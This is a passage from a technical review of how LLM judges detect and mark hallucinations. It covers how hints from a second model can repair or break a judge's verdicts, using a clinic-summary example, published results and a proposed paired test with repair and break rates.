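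The judge's prompt in step 4 presents the other model's answer under the heading "Reference" and does not warn that it may be wrong, so a careful judge would have no reason to doubt it. The system relies on the other nine answers to outweigh a wrong one.

In one example, FINCH-ZK checked an eleven-sentence biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, which said he took his doctorate at Berkeley. It flagged that one sentence and correctly changed the university to Brandeis. The final revision also added a paragraph's worth of other achievements. Three human raters compared original and revised answers to 50 other questions and preferred the revision for 42 of them. The revisions were about 50% longer, and the raters praised the extra detail as well as the corrections, so this preference isn't a clean measure of how many errors the system removed.

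### The clinic summary against three answers

Suppose that three models summarise the clinic's source:

- Answer A: "The clinic opened in 2011 and treated 340 patients in its first year."
- Answer B: "In its first year, the clinic treated 340 patients, mostly children."
- Answer C: "A clinic that opened in 2011 saw 340 patients in its first twelve months."

FINCH-ZK would treat the checked summary as one block because it is one sentence. All three answers contradict the number, so the whole sentence would score 1, including the correct detail about children. The table instead splits the summary into claims and scores each one using FINCH-ZK's weights.

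| Claim in the checked summary | A | B | C | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic treated 430 patients in its first year | no | no | no | 12/12 = 1.00 | contradicted |
| Most of them were children | neutral | yes | neutral | 1/4 = 0.25 | accurate |
| The city funded it | neutral | neutral | neutral | 1.5/3 = 0.50 | neutral |

Only answer B mentions children, but the detail stays in the accurate range because an answer that omits a detail counts for little. This result is better than the copying judge's with a single short hint. But it depends on the number of answers. If only one of ten answers mentioned children, the score would be 4.5/11, or 0.41, and the label would be neutral, the same as for the city's funding. When nine of ten answers omit a detail, the formula hardly distinguishes a rarely mentioned truth from an invention.

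The invented funding can score above 0.50 only if some answer denies it, and a summary has no reason to say that the city did not pay. Under these weights, an added detail that no answer contradicts never counts as a hallucination, although FINCH-ZK still sends neutral blocks for correction. This is a serious gap when checking against a source, because true additions are the errors that judges missed most often on FINAL.

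Because contradictions weigh so much, one wrong answer can also get a true claim flagged. If answer C had wrongly said "mostly elderly people", the true claim about children would have scored 4.5/7, or 0.64, just below the limit for a contradiction. Without answer B's support, it would have scored 5/6, or 0.83, and the system would have flagged it.

### What additional models contribute

Goel and colleagues tested detection on FELM, a set of 847 ChatGPT responses in which people had labelled 4,425 segments for factual errors. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for finding faulty sentences and for finding faulty responses.

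| Method | Sentences | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 35.4 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4 as judge, reasoning step by step | 42.0 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4 as judge, with retrieved documents | 48.3 | 56.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, with answers by Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.8 | 62.0 |
| FINCH-ZK, all ten answers by Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.5 | 62.0 |
| FINCH-ZK, answers by four models | 49.2 | 65.1 |
| FINCH-ZK, four models, with Llama 4 Scout as judge | 53.3 | 76.3 |

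The three GPT-4 results date from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how a current judge would do alone. The comparison between one and four answering models is more useful. Using four instead of Claude 4 Sonnet alone raised F1 by 0.7 points for sentences and 3.1 for responses. Most of the gain for responses came from fewer false alarms: precision rose from 77.2% to 83.8%, while recall rose only from 51.8% to 53.2%.

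ChatGPT wrote the responses under test, so Claude 4 Sonnet was already a second model. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of using several other models instead of one, not the benefit of using a second model instead of resampling the first. The benefit of using several was small, and adding still more models raised the sentence score slightly and lowered the response score slightly.

The choice of judge mattered more. Replacing Claude 3 Haiku with Llama 4 Scout raised response-level F1 by 11.2 points with the same four models answering. Splitting the output into sentences also helped. When the judge compared whole responses instead, F1 fell to 46.5 because the judge missed more than two thirds of the faulty responses. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found the same when they asked for only a yes or no on each summary.

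The correction experiment compares using other models with resampling the first. Claude 4 Sonnet chose the right option on 71.7% of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-diamond. Accuracy rose to 75.8% after FINCH-ZK revised those answers using all four models, but stayed at 71.7% when it used ten further answers from Claude 4 Sonnet alone. The difference is eight questions, and accuracy also varied with the number of answers, from 69.7% with three to 78.8% with twenty, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

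Checking one of these answers with this method cost 35 cents, 36 times as much as writing it. Using three answers and asking the judge about all the blocks in one call reduced the cost to 8 cents.

Other comparisons also show small or mixed gains from checking an answer with a second model instead of the one that wrote it. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) checks an answer by having a model regenerate the key facts in it. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each checked their own answers and the other's. For Llama's answers, the area under the precision-recall curve on two sets of questions was 0.73 and 0.66 when Llama was the checker, and 0.71 and 0.63 when Qwen was. For Qwen's answers, the two checkers scored within 0.01 of each other.

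In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) took about 40 answers per question, either all from one model or spread over a team, so the team could not do better merely by writing more. They grouped answers with the same meaning and used the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, as the warning sign, where p is the share of answers in each group. If one model gives the same wrong answer 40 times, the entropy is 0 and the answer looks safe. If half of the answers come from a second model that always gives the same different answer, the entropy rises to log 2, or 0.69.

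They formed 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models from a pool of 15 and averaged the results over 11 sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. Teams had an AUROC 5.6% higher on average than the median of their members working alone, but only 1.8% higher than the best member. Someone who knows which model is best for a task therefore gains little from a team, though 92% of these teams beat their best member. These verdicts are all on final answers to multiple-choice and mathematics questions, which a program can group without another judge.

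### When to call a second model

Part of the case for a second model is that a first model's own answers may have little more to reveal. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, tested this on short factual questions. They took ten varied answers from the model under test and had a small classifier rate, from 0 to 1, how far each answer implied each of the others. The ratings fill a ten-by-ten table. Self-consistency methods differ mainly in how they turn this table into a number. The simplest is the mean distance:

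D_self = 1 − the average of the table

To estimate how well any such method could do, Xue and colleagues trained a neural network on the tables and the correct verdicts, then tested it on new tables. For each of three models on two sets of questions, the best existing method did almost as well as the network. This suggests that better formulas for the same ten answers won't help much, though a better network might still find more in the tables.

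A second model, called the verifier, adds information by answering the same question ten times. A second table compares its answers with the first model's, and D_cross is 1 minus the average of that table. Networks trained on both tables did clearly better than networks trained on the first alone. On TriviaQA, this held even when the verifier was weaker than the model under test. A simple weighted average of D_self and D_cross did nearly as well as the networks trained on both tables. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the verifier, the largest improvement in AUROC averaged about 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions.

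These gains look larger than those of FINCH-ZK, but the comparisons differ. Xue and colleagues start from the first model's own answers, and their verifier in this experiment was the strongest model in the pool. Some of the improvement may come from asking a better model, however one compares the answers.

Their rule calls the verifier only when the first signal is unclear:

- If D_self is below a lower threshold t₁, accept the answer without calling the verifier.
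- If D_self is above an upper threshold t*, flag the answer as a hallucination, again without a call.
- If D_self is in between, call the verifier. Accept the answer if D_cross is below a third threshold t₂, and flag it otherwise.

The user first decides what share of questions the verifier can answer within the budget, then sets t₁ and t* so that this share falls between them. Choosing good thresholds requires a set of questions with known verdicts, and these experiments used 400. The next table shows how many questions had to go to Llama-3-70B-Instruct to keep a given part of the largest improvement.

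| Part of the improvement kept | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 48.5% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 53.0% | 52.0% |
| 90% | 83.0% | 70.5% | 65.0% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 78.5% | 72.0% |

Keeping 95% of the improvement saves between 13.5% and 28% of the calls, which is modest if the verifier is large. With a verifier ten times the size of the model under test, calling it for every question adds about ten times the computation of the self-consistency check, and calling it for 72% of questions adds about seven times. The rule is more attractive for someone who can accept 70% of the improvement for less than half of the calls. With a weak verifier, an intermediate number of calls also gave better results than calling it for every question.

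One of the paper's examples shows a weakness of the rule. Asked who first sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)", Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered Elkie Brooks nine times out of ten. The correct answer is Chris Rea, which the weaker Mixtral-8x7B gave all ten times. D_cross was 0.922, which clearly signalled a problem, but D_self was only 0.183 because Llama's answers were so consistent. If t₁ had been 0.2, the rule would have accepted the wrong answer without calling Mixtral. The rule can therefore skip the calls that would catch a model's most confident mistakes, which are the main reason for having a verifier.

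The rule also can't show which part of an answer is wrong. D_self and D_cross describe how a model responds to a question, and they don't depend on the wording of the checked answer. They could at most suggest that something in the clinic summary needs checking.

### Comparing answers token by token

In *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, one Mu-SHROOM team (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) used cross-model consistency to mark hallucinated spans. They had GPT-4o-mini write many alternative answers to each question. For each token of the checked answer, a program found the most similar token in each alternative and took the median of these similarities as the token's consistency score. It marked tokens below a threshold as hallucinated and gave each word the label that most of its tokens had. The team used a small set of annotated answers to set a separate threshold for each model that had written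 the checked answers.

They ran the same program using more answers from the original model instead of GPT-4o-mini's. They also prompted GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary judge, once with only the question and the checked answer, and once with five possible answers it had written itself. The table gives the mean IoU for the ten languages that had annotated examples and the four that didn't.

| Method | Ten languages | Four languages |
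|---|---|---|
| Mark every character | 0.375 | 0.269 |
| Token comparison with the original model's answers | 0.409 | 0.281 |
| Token comparison with GPT-4o-mini's answers | 0.469 | 0.415 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge, no alternative answers | 0.504 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge, with five answers of its own | 0.517 | 0.499 |

This is the most direct evidence of how much a second model improves localization over resampling the first. Using GPT-4o-mini's answers raised IoU by 0.060 in the ten languages and 0.134 in the other four. GPT-4o-mini was also stronger than most of the models under test, so the gain reflects both using a different model and using a better one. The number of answers had little effect in tuning, where cutting it to five lowered the average IoU by at most 0.015.

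But asking GPT-4o-mini to mark the errors worked better on average than aligning tokens with its answers. Alignment did clearly better only in Finnish (0.601 against 0.538 for the better prompt), French (0.571 against 0.486) and Chinese (0.479 against 0.423, when the thresholds came from twice as many annotated answers). Wastl and colleagues suggest that in such languages GPT-4o-mini may know the right answer but be less good at locating the errors.

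The token method is also more likely than FINCH-ZK to mark details that other answers omit. It compares word meanings and has no equivalent of "neutral". Because it takes the median similarity, a word needs a close match in about half of the alternative answers. In the clinic example, only answer B contains "children", so the word's median similarity would be low and the program would probably mark it, even though one answer confirms it and none contradicts it.

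The last two rows of the table can be compared with Tufa and colleagues' result, where showing the same judge an answer of its own raised IoU by 0.090. Over the same 14 languages, Wastl and colleagues gained only about 0.016 from five answers. Without any reference, their judge already scored 0.496, against 0.452 for Tufa and colleagues' judge. Some of Tufa and colleagues' larger gain may therefore have come from improving a weak prompt, so a developer should refine the prompt without a hint before measuring what a hint adds.

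### A parallel from machine translation

*COMET-poly* (Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a machine translation metric improves when it is also given another system's translation of the same sentence. The metric predicts the quality score a human would give, which is closer to judging a whole answer than to locating its errors. The researchers took COMET, a small model trained to score a translation from the source sentence alone, and retrained it with one additional translation as input. On translations from a 2024 competition, the metric's rank correlation with human scores (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) rose from 0.079 to 0.118 with a randomly chosen additional translation, and to 0.127 with the one most similar to the translation being scored.

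The additional translation helped most when the checked one was poor, and its own quality made little difference. The cases that improved most included wrong numbers, added explanations, refusals to translate, and untranslated source text. The additional translation didn't contain the same error, so it acted as a substitute for a human reference. This is clearest with a wrong number, like the 430 in the clinic summary.

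An LLM judge did not benefit from seeing a second translation. When Llama 3.3 70B scored the translations from a prompt, its correlation was 0.199 without a second translation and 0.185 with the most similar one. Its correlation without the second translation was already well above COMET's, and Züfle and colleagues suggest that it may already have caught the failures that the second translation exposed. COMET had also learned from about 600,000 human scores how to use the second translation, whereas Llama had only its prompt. That prompt introduced the second text as "an example translation" and included no instruction to look for differences between the two.

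## Measuring how right and wrong hints change the judge's verdict

Showing Llama 3.3 70B a second translation hardly changed how well its scores matched human ones. The translation may have had no effect, or it may have improved some scores and worsened about as many others. The average would be about the same in either case, so to tell which happened, a developer has to compare the judge's verdicts on each output with and without the hint.

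### The paired test

In a paired test, the judge checks each output several times in separate conversations, so it never sees its earlier verdicts. The source, the output and the instructions stay the same, and only the hint changes. For the clinic summary, the conditions could be:

- **Blind.** The prompt contains no hint.
- **Right hint.** "Another model's summary: The clinic treated 340 patients, most of them children."
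- **Wrong hint.** "Another model's summary: The clinic treated 340 patients, most of them elderly."
- **Same hint, different label.** "Your own earlier summary: The clinic treated 340 patients, most of them elderly."

The right and wrong hints differ in one word. If the judge marks "children" as an error after reading the wrong hint but not after reading the right one, this difference is the likely cause. Changing the label shows whether the judge responds to the hint's supposed author or only to its content.

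A hint can be right on one point and wrong on another. The wrong hint above still exposes the error in "430", so the experimenter has to record whether a hint is right on each point as well as overall.

Developers should also run the blind condition twice, because a judge's replies can vary between runs on the same input. If 5% of its verdicts change between two blind runs, a similar rate of change after adding a hint is no evidence that the hint had an effect.

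Wrong hints can come from the hint model's own mistakes or from editing right hints. The model's own mistakes are more realistic, but there may be few of them, and they probably fall on difficult items, where the verdict the judge gives without a hint is easier to overturn. Editing supplies a wrong hint for every item, but the edited hints may be more or less convincing than real mistakes.

### Repair rate, break rate and net effect

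Three numbers describe the result:

- repair rate = verdicts corrected / cases where the blind verdict is wrong and the hint is right
- break rate = verdicts overturned / cases where the blind verdict is right and the hint is wrong
- net effect = accuracy with the hint − accuracy without it

Comparing average accuracy with and without hints shows only the net effect, which can be the same for two judges that respond to hints very differently. Suppose judges A and B each give the right verdict on 800 of 1,000 summaries without a hint. For each judge, the hint is right in 100 of the 200 cases the judge gets wrong, and wrong in 100 of the 800 cases the judge gets right. In all other cases, the hint and the judge's verdict without a hint are both right or both wrong, and for simplicity we assume the hint doesn't change the verdict.

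| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | 20% | 80% |
| Break rate | 10% | 70% |
| Verdicts repaired | 20 | 80 |
| Verdicts broken | 10 | 70 |
| Accuracy with the hint | 81% | 81% |
| Accuracy with a worse hint model | 79% | 70% |

The hint raises both judges' accuracy by one point, but it changes 30 of A's verdicts and 150 of B's. This matters when the hint model is less reliable. The last row assumes the hint model is right in only 50 of the 200 cases the judge gets wrong, and wrong in 200 of the 800 the judge gets right. The hint then lowers judge A's accuracy by one point and judge B's by ten. A developer who had measured only average accuracy could not have predicted this difference.

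A high repair rate means little without the break rate, especially if the judge has only two possible verdicts, because any change to a wrong verdict then makes it right. A hint that made the judge choose at random would repair half of its errors and also break half of its right verdicts.

AUROC can hide such changes too, because it depends only on the order of the judge's scores. As Ma and colleagues point out, a judge may lower its scores for right and wrong values alike. AUROC then stays the same, but a system that accepts everything above a fixed threshold will reject more right values. The scale of the scores also varies greatly between judges. On ComplexFuncBench, the threshold that accepted 80% of the right values was 0.002 for one judge and 0.631 for another. A developer whose system uses a threshold should therefore choose it beforehand and calculate the repair and break rates at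 that threshold.

### A second model's statement about an image

Shu (2026), in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, reports an experiment from August 2026 that comes close to the full paired test. The judges were seven vision-language models, each from a different company, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Given an image, a question and two answers, each judge had to choose the better answer. The experiment used 1,100 items from VL-RewardBench, where people had labelled the better answer, and 179 items from RLAIF-V, a collection of preferred and rejected answers.

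The judges chose between two answers without a hint and with each of three kinds of hint. One kind was a reference sentence by a strong model outside the panel. For the other two, every judge first answered a question about the point where the two answers disagreed, without seeing either answer. If the answers gave different colours for a car, for instance, the question might have been what colour the car was. The final prompt then quoted either the judge's own reply or the reply of another judge on the panel, whom Shu calls a peer.

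| Added to the judge's prompt | Accuracy, larger dataset | Accuracy, smaller dataset | Blind errors corrected | Net effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 58.1% | | |
| Reference sentence by an outside model | 82.0% | 61.3% | 35.1% | +1.89 (0.70 to 3.07) |
| The judge's own statement | 79.5% | 65.6% | 36.9% | −0.15 (−1.48 to 1.25) |
| A peer's statement | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.6% | +1.05 (−0.66 to 2.78) |

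The peer's statement corrected the most errors, but only the outside model's sentence had a net effect clearly above zero, so the peer's statement must have overturned more right verdicts. It overturned roughly one right verdict in nine. The blind judges were right 77.6% of the time over both datasets, so correcting 44.6% of their errors would add 10 points. The net gain was about 1 point, which implies a loss of about 9 points from overturned right verdicts.

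That estimate is rough because the table's columns evidently don't cover the same verdicts. The peer's statement raises accuracy by 1.5 points on the larger dataset and 8.2 on the smaller, but the net effect for both together is 1.05, lower than either gain.

The column of corrected errors probably understates the repair rate defined above, because Shu divides by all blind errors, including those where the hint was wrong. However, the judge's own statement corrected 36.9% of the errors with no second model involved. Some of those corrections may be chance, since any changed error counts as a correction, and some may come from making the judge look at the disputed detail before it read the two answers. The peer's statement corrected 44.6%, and the 7.7-point difference is a better estimate of the second model's contribution than the full 44.6%.

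Shu measured the break rate on cases where the blind verdict was right and the peer's statement was wrong. The judge changed its verdict in 23.6% of 502 such cases on the larger dataset and in 12.5% of 38, or about five cases, on the smaller. Even if those 38 cases were independent, the smaller dataset's result would be compatible with a break rate anywhere from about 6% to 27%, so the two rates aren't clearly different. Deliberately false statements overturned about a third of right verdicts on both datasets, so testing with them may overstate the damage from a hint model's ordinary mistakes.

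The content of the statements mattered. When judges kept a right verdict, the peer's statement was correct 18.9 points more often than when they abandoned one. For the judge's own statements, the difference was 26.4 points. Whether a statement was labeled as the judge's own or a peer's hardly mattered. Shu showed each judge its own statement again, word for word, but presented it as a peer's. Among 4,212 verdicts that had been right without a hint, this changed the share overturned by −0.17 points (interval −0.68 to 0.35).

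This suggests that a developer can't make a judge much more critical of a hint only by attributing it to another model. But Shu compared only the labels "your own" and "a peer's". A label such as "correct answer", or a warning that the hint may be wrong, could have a larger effect because it also indicates how the judge should use the text.

These judges also apparently made little use of the image, which is another reason for caution. When Shu replaced it with an unrelated one, accuracy on the larger dataset fell only from 80.0% to 77.3%, and with no image it was still 67.9%. A hint may have more influence on a judge that makes so little use of its source than on one that can find "340 patients" in a sentence. Shu also describes a way to screen statements before the judge sees them, but all the results above are for unscreened statements.

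### Other people's views beside the answer being rated

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) studies ratings instead of choices. A model first answered a factual question in one to three sentences. It then read the views of six named people and answered again. The names and views were invented. All six people gave the correct answer, all six gave the same wrong one, or they split evenly. Judges rated the second answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once without the six views in the prompt and once with them. They received no instructions on how to use the views.

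Holding the answer fixed was essential because the views had already changed it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a classifier estimated how strongly each answer supported the wrong claim. The average was 14.2% when the model had seen no views, 32.6% after six wrong ones and 9.0% after six correct ones. If a system shows the same hint to both the model writing the answer and the judge, a fall in ratings could therefore come from worse answers or from the judge reacting to the hint.

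Guerra and colleagues summarised each judge's reaction in a statistical model of its ratings. In simplified form, the rating depends on

α(θ − β) + γd

where θ is the quality of the answer, β is how strict the judge is and α is how well it distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The term γd applies only if the judge sees the views, and d is 1 if they are all correct, 0 if they are split and −1 if they are all wrong. A positive γ means that correct views raised the ratings and wrong views lowered them. A negative γ means the reverse. The table gives γ for four small open-weight judges on three sets of 500 questions each, and for two OpenAI judges on TruthfulQA only.

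| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | | |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |

For Mistral on TruthfulQA, six correct views multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.9 (e to the power 0.64), and six wrong ones divided them by the same factor. Four judges moved in the opposite direction. Qwen showed almost no effect on TruthfulQA but a clear one on the other two sets. The effect sizes for the two OpenAI judges aren't directly comparable with the rest because Guerra and colleagues estimated them separately.

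The four open-weight judges average about +0.02 on TruthfulQA, so someone who pooled their ratings would conclude that the views had no effect, even though three of the four judges reacted clearly.

The sign of γ isn't enough to tell whether a judge copied the views, because the statistical model doesn't include whether the rated answer agreed with them. When all six views are wrong, a judge that simply rewards agreement will raise the rating of an answer that adopted their claim, which pushes γ down, and lower the rating of an answer that resisted it, which pushes γ up. The same habit can therefore produce either sign, depending on how many answers adopted the claim.

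A γ near zero doesn't prove that a judge ignored the views either. If a judge rated every answer higher whenever views were present, the increases under correct and wrong views would cancel out. A paired test avoids both problems by recording, for each item, whether the hint was right and whether it agreed with the checked output.

Guerra and colleagues also tested whether the ratings measured truthfulness. The four open-weight judges rated the benchmarks' correct answers and one wrong answer to each question, with and without the correct answer in the prompt.

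| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |
| Mean rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Mean rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |

The gap between the two means grew from 1.59 to 3.30 points, but this comparison overstates how much a second model's answer could help. The reference was always correct, and the prompt described it as correct. The prompt also asked the judge to rate consistency with the reference instead of truthfulness. When the judge rated a correct answer, the reference was that same answer, so the judge only had to recognise that two texts matched. The 97.5% is best read as the result for an always-correct hint on an unusually easy comparison.

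The 73.3% is more informative about blind judging. These small judges withheld a high rating from more than a quarter of correct answers. They also often disagreed with one another on the same answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Such a judge makes many errors that a good hint could correct, but its blind verdicts are also less stable, which makes the repeated blind run more important.

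### Changing one value in the hint

Ma and colleagues provide the most controlled comparison of right and wrong hints. They checked the values in software commands using the 8B and 27B judges and two scoring models that return a probability instead of text.

How much a right hint helped depended first on whether the judge could see the source. In one test, the researchers placed the text containing the correct value either in the part of the log that the judge saw or past the cutoff. A wrong value was visible both times. Without a hint, the judges' AUROC was 91.89 to 99.88 when the correct value was visible. When it was cut off, AUROC fell to 39.80 to 49.03, slightly worse than chance, because the judges rated the visible wrong value above the correct one. A hint from a model that had read the whole log then raised AUROC to 98.40 to 99.59. As on ComplexFuncBench, the hint supplied information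 that the judge lacked, so a developer testing whether hints help a judge check outputs should give the judge the whole source in every condition.

The hint also helped less when the judge reasoned before answering. With the full log in the prompt, the hint raised the 27B judge's AUROC on ComplexFuncBench from 85.45 to 96.01 without reasoning, and from 90.27 to 94.74 with reasoning. Reasoning and the hint apparently fixed some of the same errors, so a repair rate measured on a judge without reasoning may be too high for one that reasons.

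Ma and colleagues created the wrong hints by taking hints that named the correct value and replacing it with a wrong value for the same field, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. On FC-RewardBench and ComplexFuncBench, the wrong values were actual mistakes by other models. Among correct values that a judge had accepted without a hint, the swap lowered acceptance by 10.85 to 53.62 points, depending on the judge and benchmark. Among wrong values that it had rejected, the swap raised acceptance by 11.00 to 50.74 points.

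The ranges are wide, so a break rate measured on one judge may not apply to another. Ma and colleagues' figures also include both ways a wrong hint can do harm. In the clinic example, a judge could start marking "children" because the hint has "elderly", or stop marking "430" because the hint has the same number.

These two kinds of harm can differ in size. For FinTrace, a third benchmark made up of financial queries, the researchers generated the wrong values by rule, and the blind judges rarely accepted them. A hint naming such a value raised its acceptance by at most 20.20 points, but the same hints lowered acceptance of the correct value by between 26.40 and 73.20 points for three of the four judges. Wrong hints seem to make judges doubt a correct value more easily than accept an unlikely one, which would mean more false alarms from a judge that marks hallucinations.

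Judges can also do the opposite and disregard what the prompt gives them. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told thirteen judges to grade short factual answers strictly against a reference, then replaced the reference with a false one. The instructions required judges to accept answers that matched the false reference, but many rejected them, apparently because of their own knowledge of the real answer. On the science question set SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy, measured against the reference it was given, fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the false reference was a random term of the same type. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

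Ignoring the false reference counted as a mistake in that task, but it would be the right response to a false hint. Lee and colleagues' results therefore suggest that break rates will be low when the judge knows the subject well. A low break rate would not show that the judge had checked the hint against the source. A judge does not learn from its training how many patients a particular clinic treated or which ID belongs to a rental car, so a test on well-known facts could make it look far more resistant to false hints than it will be on private documents.

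The wrong hints also have to be plausible. Most of the judges Lee and colleagues tested disregarded random replacements more often than plausible ones. If the hints were obviously absurd, few judges would follow them, and the break rate would be misleadingly low.

A judge's own ability also affects repairs. On mathematics, reasoning and finance questions that a judge can't answer correctly, its verdicts agree poorly with those of human experts. A reference that the judge wrote itself doesn't reliably help, because it is likely to contain the same mistake. A correct reference raises agreement sharply, and a model's answer that experts have confirmed works about as well as one written by a person. A second model can help most on these questions, provided that it doesn't fail on them too.

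However, a slightly wrong reference can be worse than none on such questions, because it makes judges reject correct answers. A completely unrelated text does not have this effect. When judges pass an answer that contradicts a wrong reference, they have occasionally noticed the error and overruled the reference, but usually they have missed the contradiction.

### From choices and ratings to marked words

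None of these judges had to mark words. Shu's judge chose between two answers, Guerra and colleagues' gave ratings, and Lee and colleagues' graded whole answers. Ma and colleagues' task is the closest to localization because each verdict was on one value, much like a verdict on "430" alone. But the researchers told the judge which value to check, and in localization the judge has to find the error first.

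Some of the findings probably still apply. Wrong hints made judges abandon right verdicts in every experiment that measured this, so a developer should expect them to cause some wrong verdicts here too. Judges also reacted so differently to hints that a developer can get a usable estimate of the effect only by testing the judge they use.

The sizes of the effects are less likely to carry over to localization. When there are only two answers, a judge that abandons the wrong one gets the right one. In localization, a judge that abandons a wrong mark may put another wrong mark elsewhere, so mistakes should be harder to repair. Hints that point to a specific detail may help more in localization, because missed errors are a large part of the problem. A false mark also lowers IoU far more in a summary without errors than in one with errors.

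To adapt the paired test, the experimenter can score the particular phrases on which the hint and the output disagree. Scores for the whole output are too coarse. If a long summary contains 60 characters of errors, repairing a three-digit number raises recall by only 5 points, and a few changed span boundaries elsewhere could easily hide that. The test could work as follows:

1. Before running the judge, list the phrases in the output that the hint contradicts.
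2. Use the human annotations to record whether the output or the hint is right about each phrase.
3. Compare the judge's marks on these phrases with and without the hint. Count a phrase as marked if the judge marks at least half of its characters, so that small differences in boundaries don't register as changes.
4. Calculate the repair and break rates over phrases, not over whole outputs.

A hint can also do harm by agreeing with an error, so the experimenter should make a second list of phrases that the hint repeats and report the results separately. The table shows one example of each possible change in the clinic summary.

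| Hint | Phrase in the summary | Blind judge | Hinted judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "340 patients" | "430" (wrong) | doesn't mark it | marks it | repair |
| "most of them elderly" | "most of them children" (right) | doesn't mark it | marks it | break |
| "most of them children" | "most of them children" (right) | marks it | doesn't mark it | repair |
| "430 patients" | "430" (wrong) | marks it | doesn't mark it | break |

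The phrase "city funding" belongs on neither list if the hint contains nothing about funding, but marks on such phrases are still worth counting. If the judge begins to mark many true details that are missing from the hint, it is treating omissions as errors. If it stops marking real errors that are missing from the hint, it may be checking only what the hint contains. The difference between the two blind runs is the baseline for judging either change.

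The break rate usually needs the most data. Estimating a rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 independent cases in which the blind verdict is right and the hint is wrong. If the hint is wrong about 10% of phrases, and the judge is right about 80% of those without it, such cases make up 8% of all phrases. Collecting 250 of them would take more than 3,000 annotated phrases, and more still if many come from the same outputs, because errors within one output are rarely independent. Edited hints greatly reduce this number. A practical compromise is to use edited hints for the main estimate, then check whether the judge reacts the same way to a smaller set of the hint model's real mistakes.

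## How the judge copies a hint, and how it ignores one

Repair and break rates measure how often a hint changes the judge's verdict, but not how the judge used the hint. The judge can reach the same verdict by checking the hint against the source, copying it, or overriding it, which means trusting what it learned in training over the texts in the prompt.

### Telling the three behaviours apart

Suppose the hint repeats the error in the clinic summary: "Another model's summary: The clinic treated 430 patients." A judge that checks the source finds 340 and marks "430", while a judge that copies the hint leaves the number unmarked because the hint and the summary agree. Suppose also that the clinic is famous and the judge learned in training that it treated 340 patients. A judge that overrides the hint with what it learned in training would mark "430" without using the source, so its verdict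 would match that of the judge that checks.

An experimenter can separate the three by changing the number in the source and the number in the hint independently, while keeping "430" in the summary.

| Number in the source | Number in the hint | Judge that checks | Judge that copies | Judge that overrides, remembering 340 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 340 | marks "430" | marks "430" | marks "430" |
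| 340 | 430 | marks "430" | doesn't mark it | marks "430" |
| 430 | 340 | doesn't mark it | marks "430" | marks "430" |
| 430 | 430 | doesn't mark it | doesn't mark it | marks "430" |

When the source and the hint both give 340, all three judges are right, so good results with correct hints aren't evidence that a judge checks anything. The copying judge fails when the hint is wrong, and the overriding judge fails when the source is changed to 430, because it still marks as an error a number that the source now supports.

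The experimenter also needs the blind verdict, because a judge that overlooks the transposed digits without a hint will probably also overlook them when the hint repeats them, and that isn't copying. A real judge won't behave the same way on every item, so the useful result is how often each pattern occurs over many items. Published experiments cover only parts of this design, mostly with scores or whole answers instead of marked words.

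The text under review can mislead a judge even without a hint. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study that helped make LLM judges popular, listed limited reasoning ability among the judges' weaknesses. A judge could solve a simple math problem when asked it separately, yet misgrade answers to the same problem because the answers in its prompt misled it. If a hint repeats an error from the text, such a judge sees the wrong answer twice.

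### Earlier scores as anchors

An earlier score can also change a judge's verdict, even though it contains no evidence that the judge could check. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight judges to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was the threshold for acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers of moderate to good quality. Each judge scored every text under three conditions:

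- **No history.** The prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide.
- **Revision only.** The prompt added that the text was a revision.
- **Earlier score.** The prompt added that the text was a revision, the number of the attempt, and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number below 4, but the prompt presented it as genuine. The table compares this condition with no history.

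| Judge | Change in mean score (95% interval) | Change in acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −3.1 |
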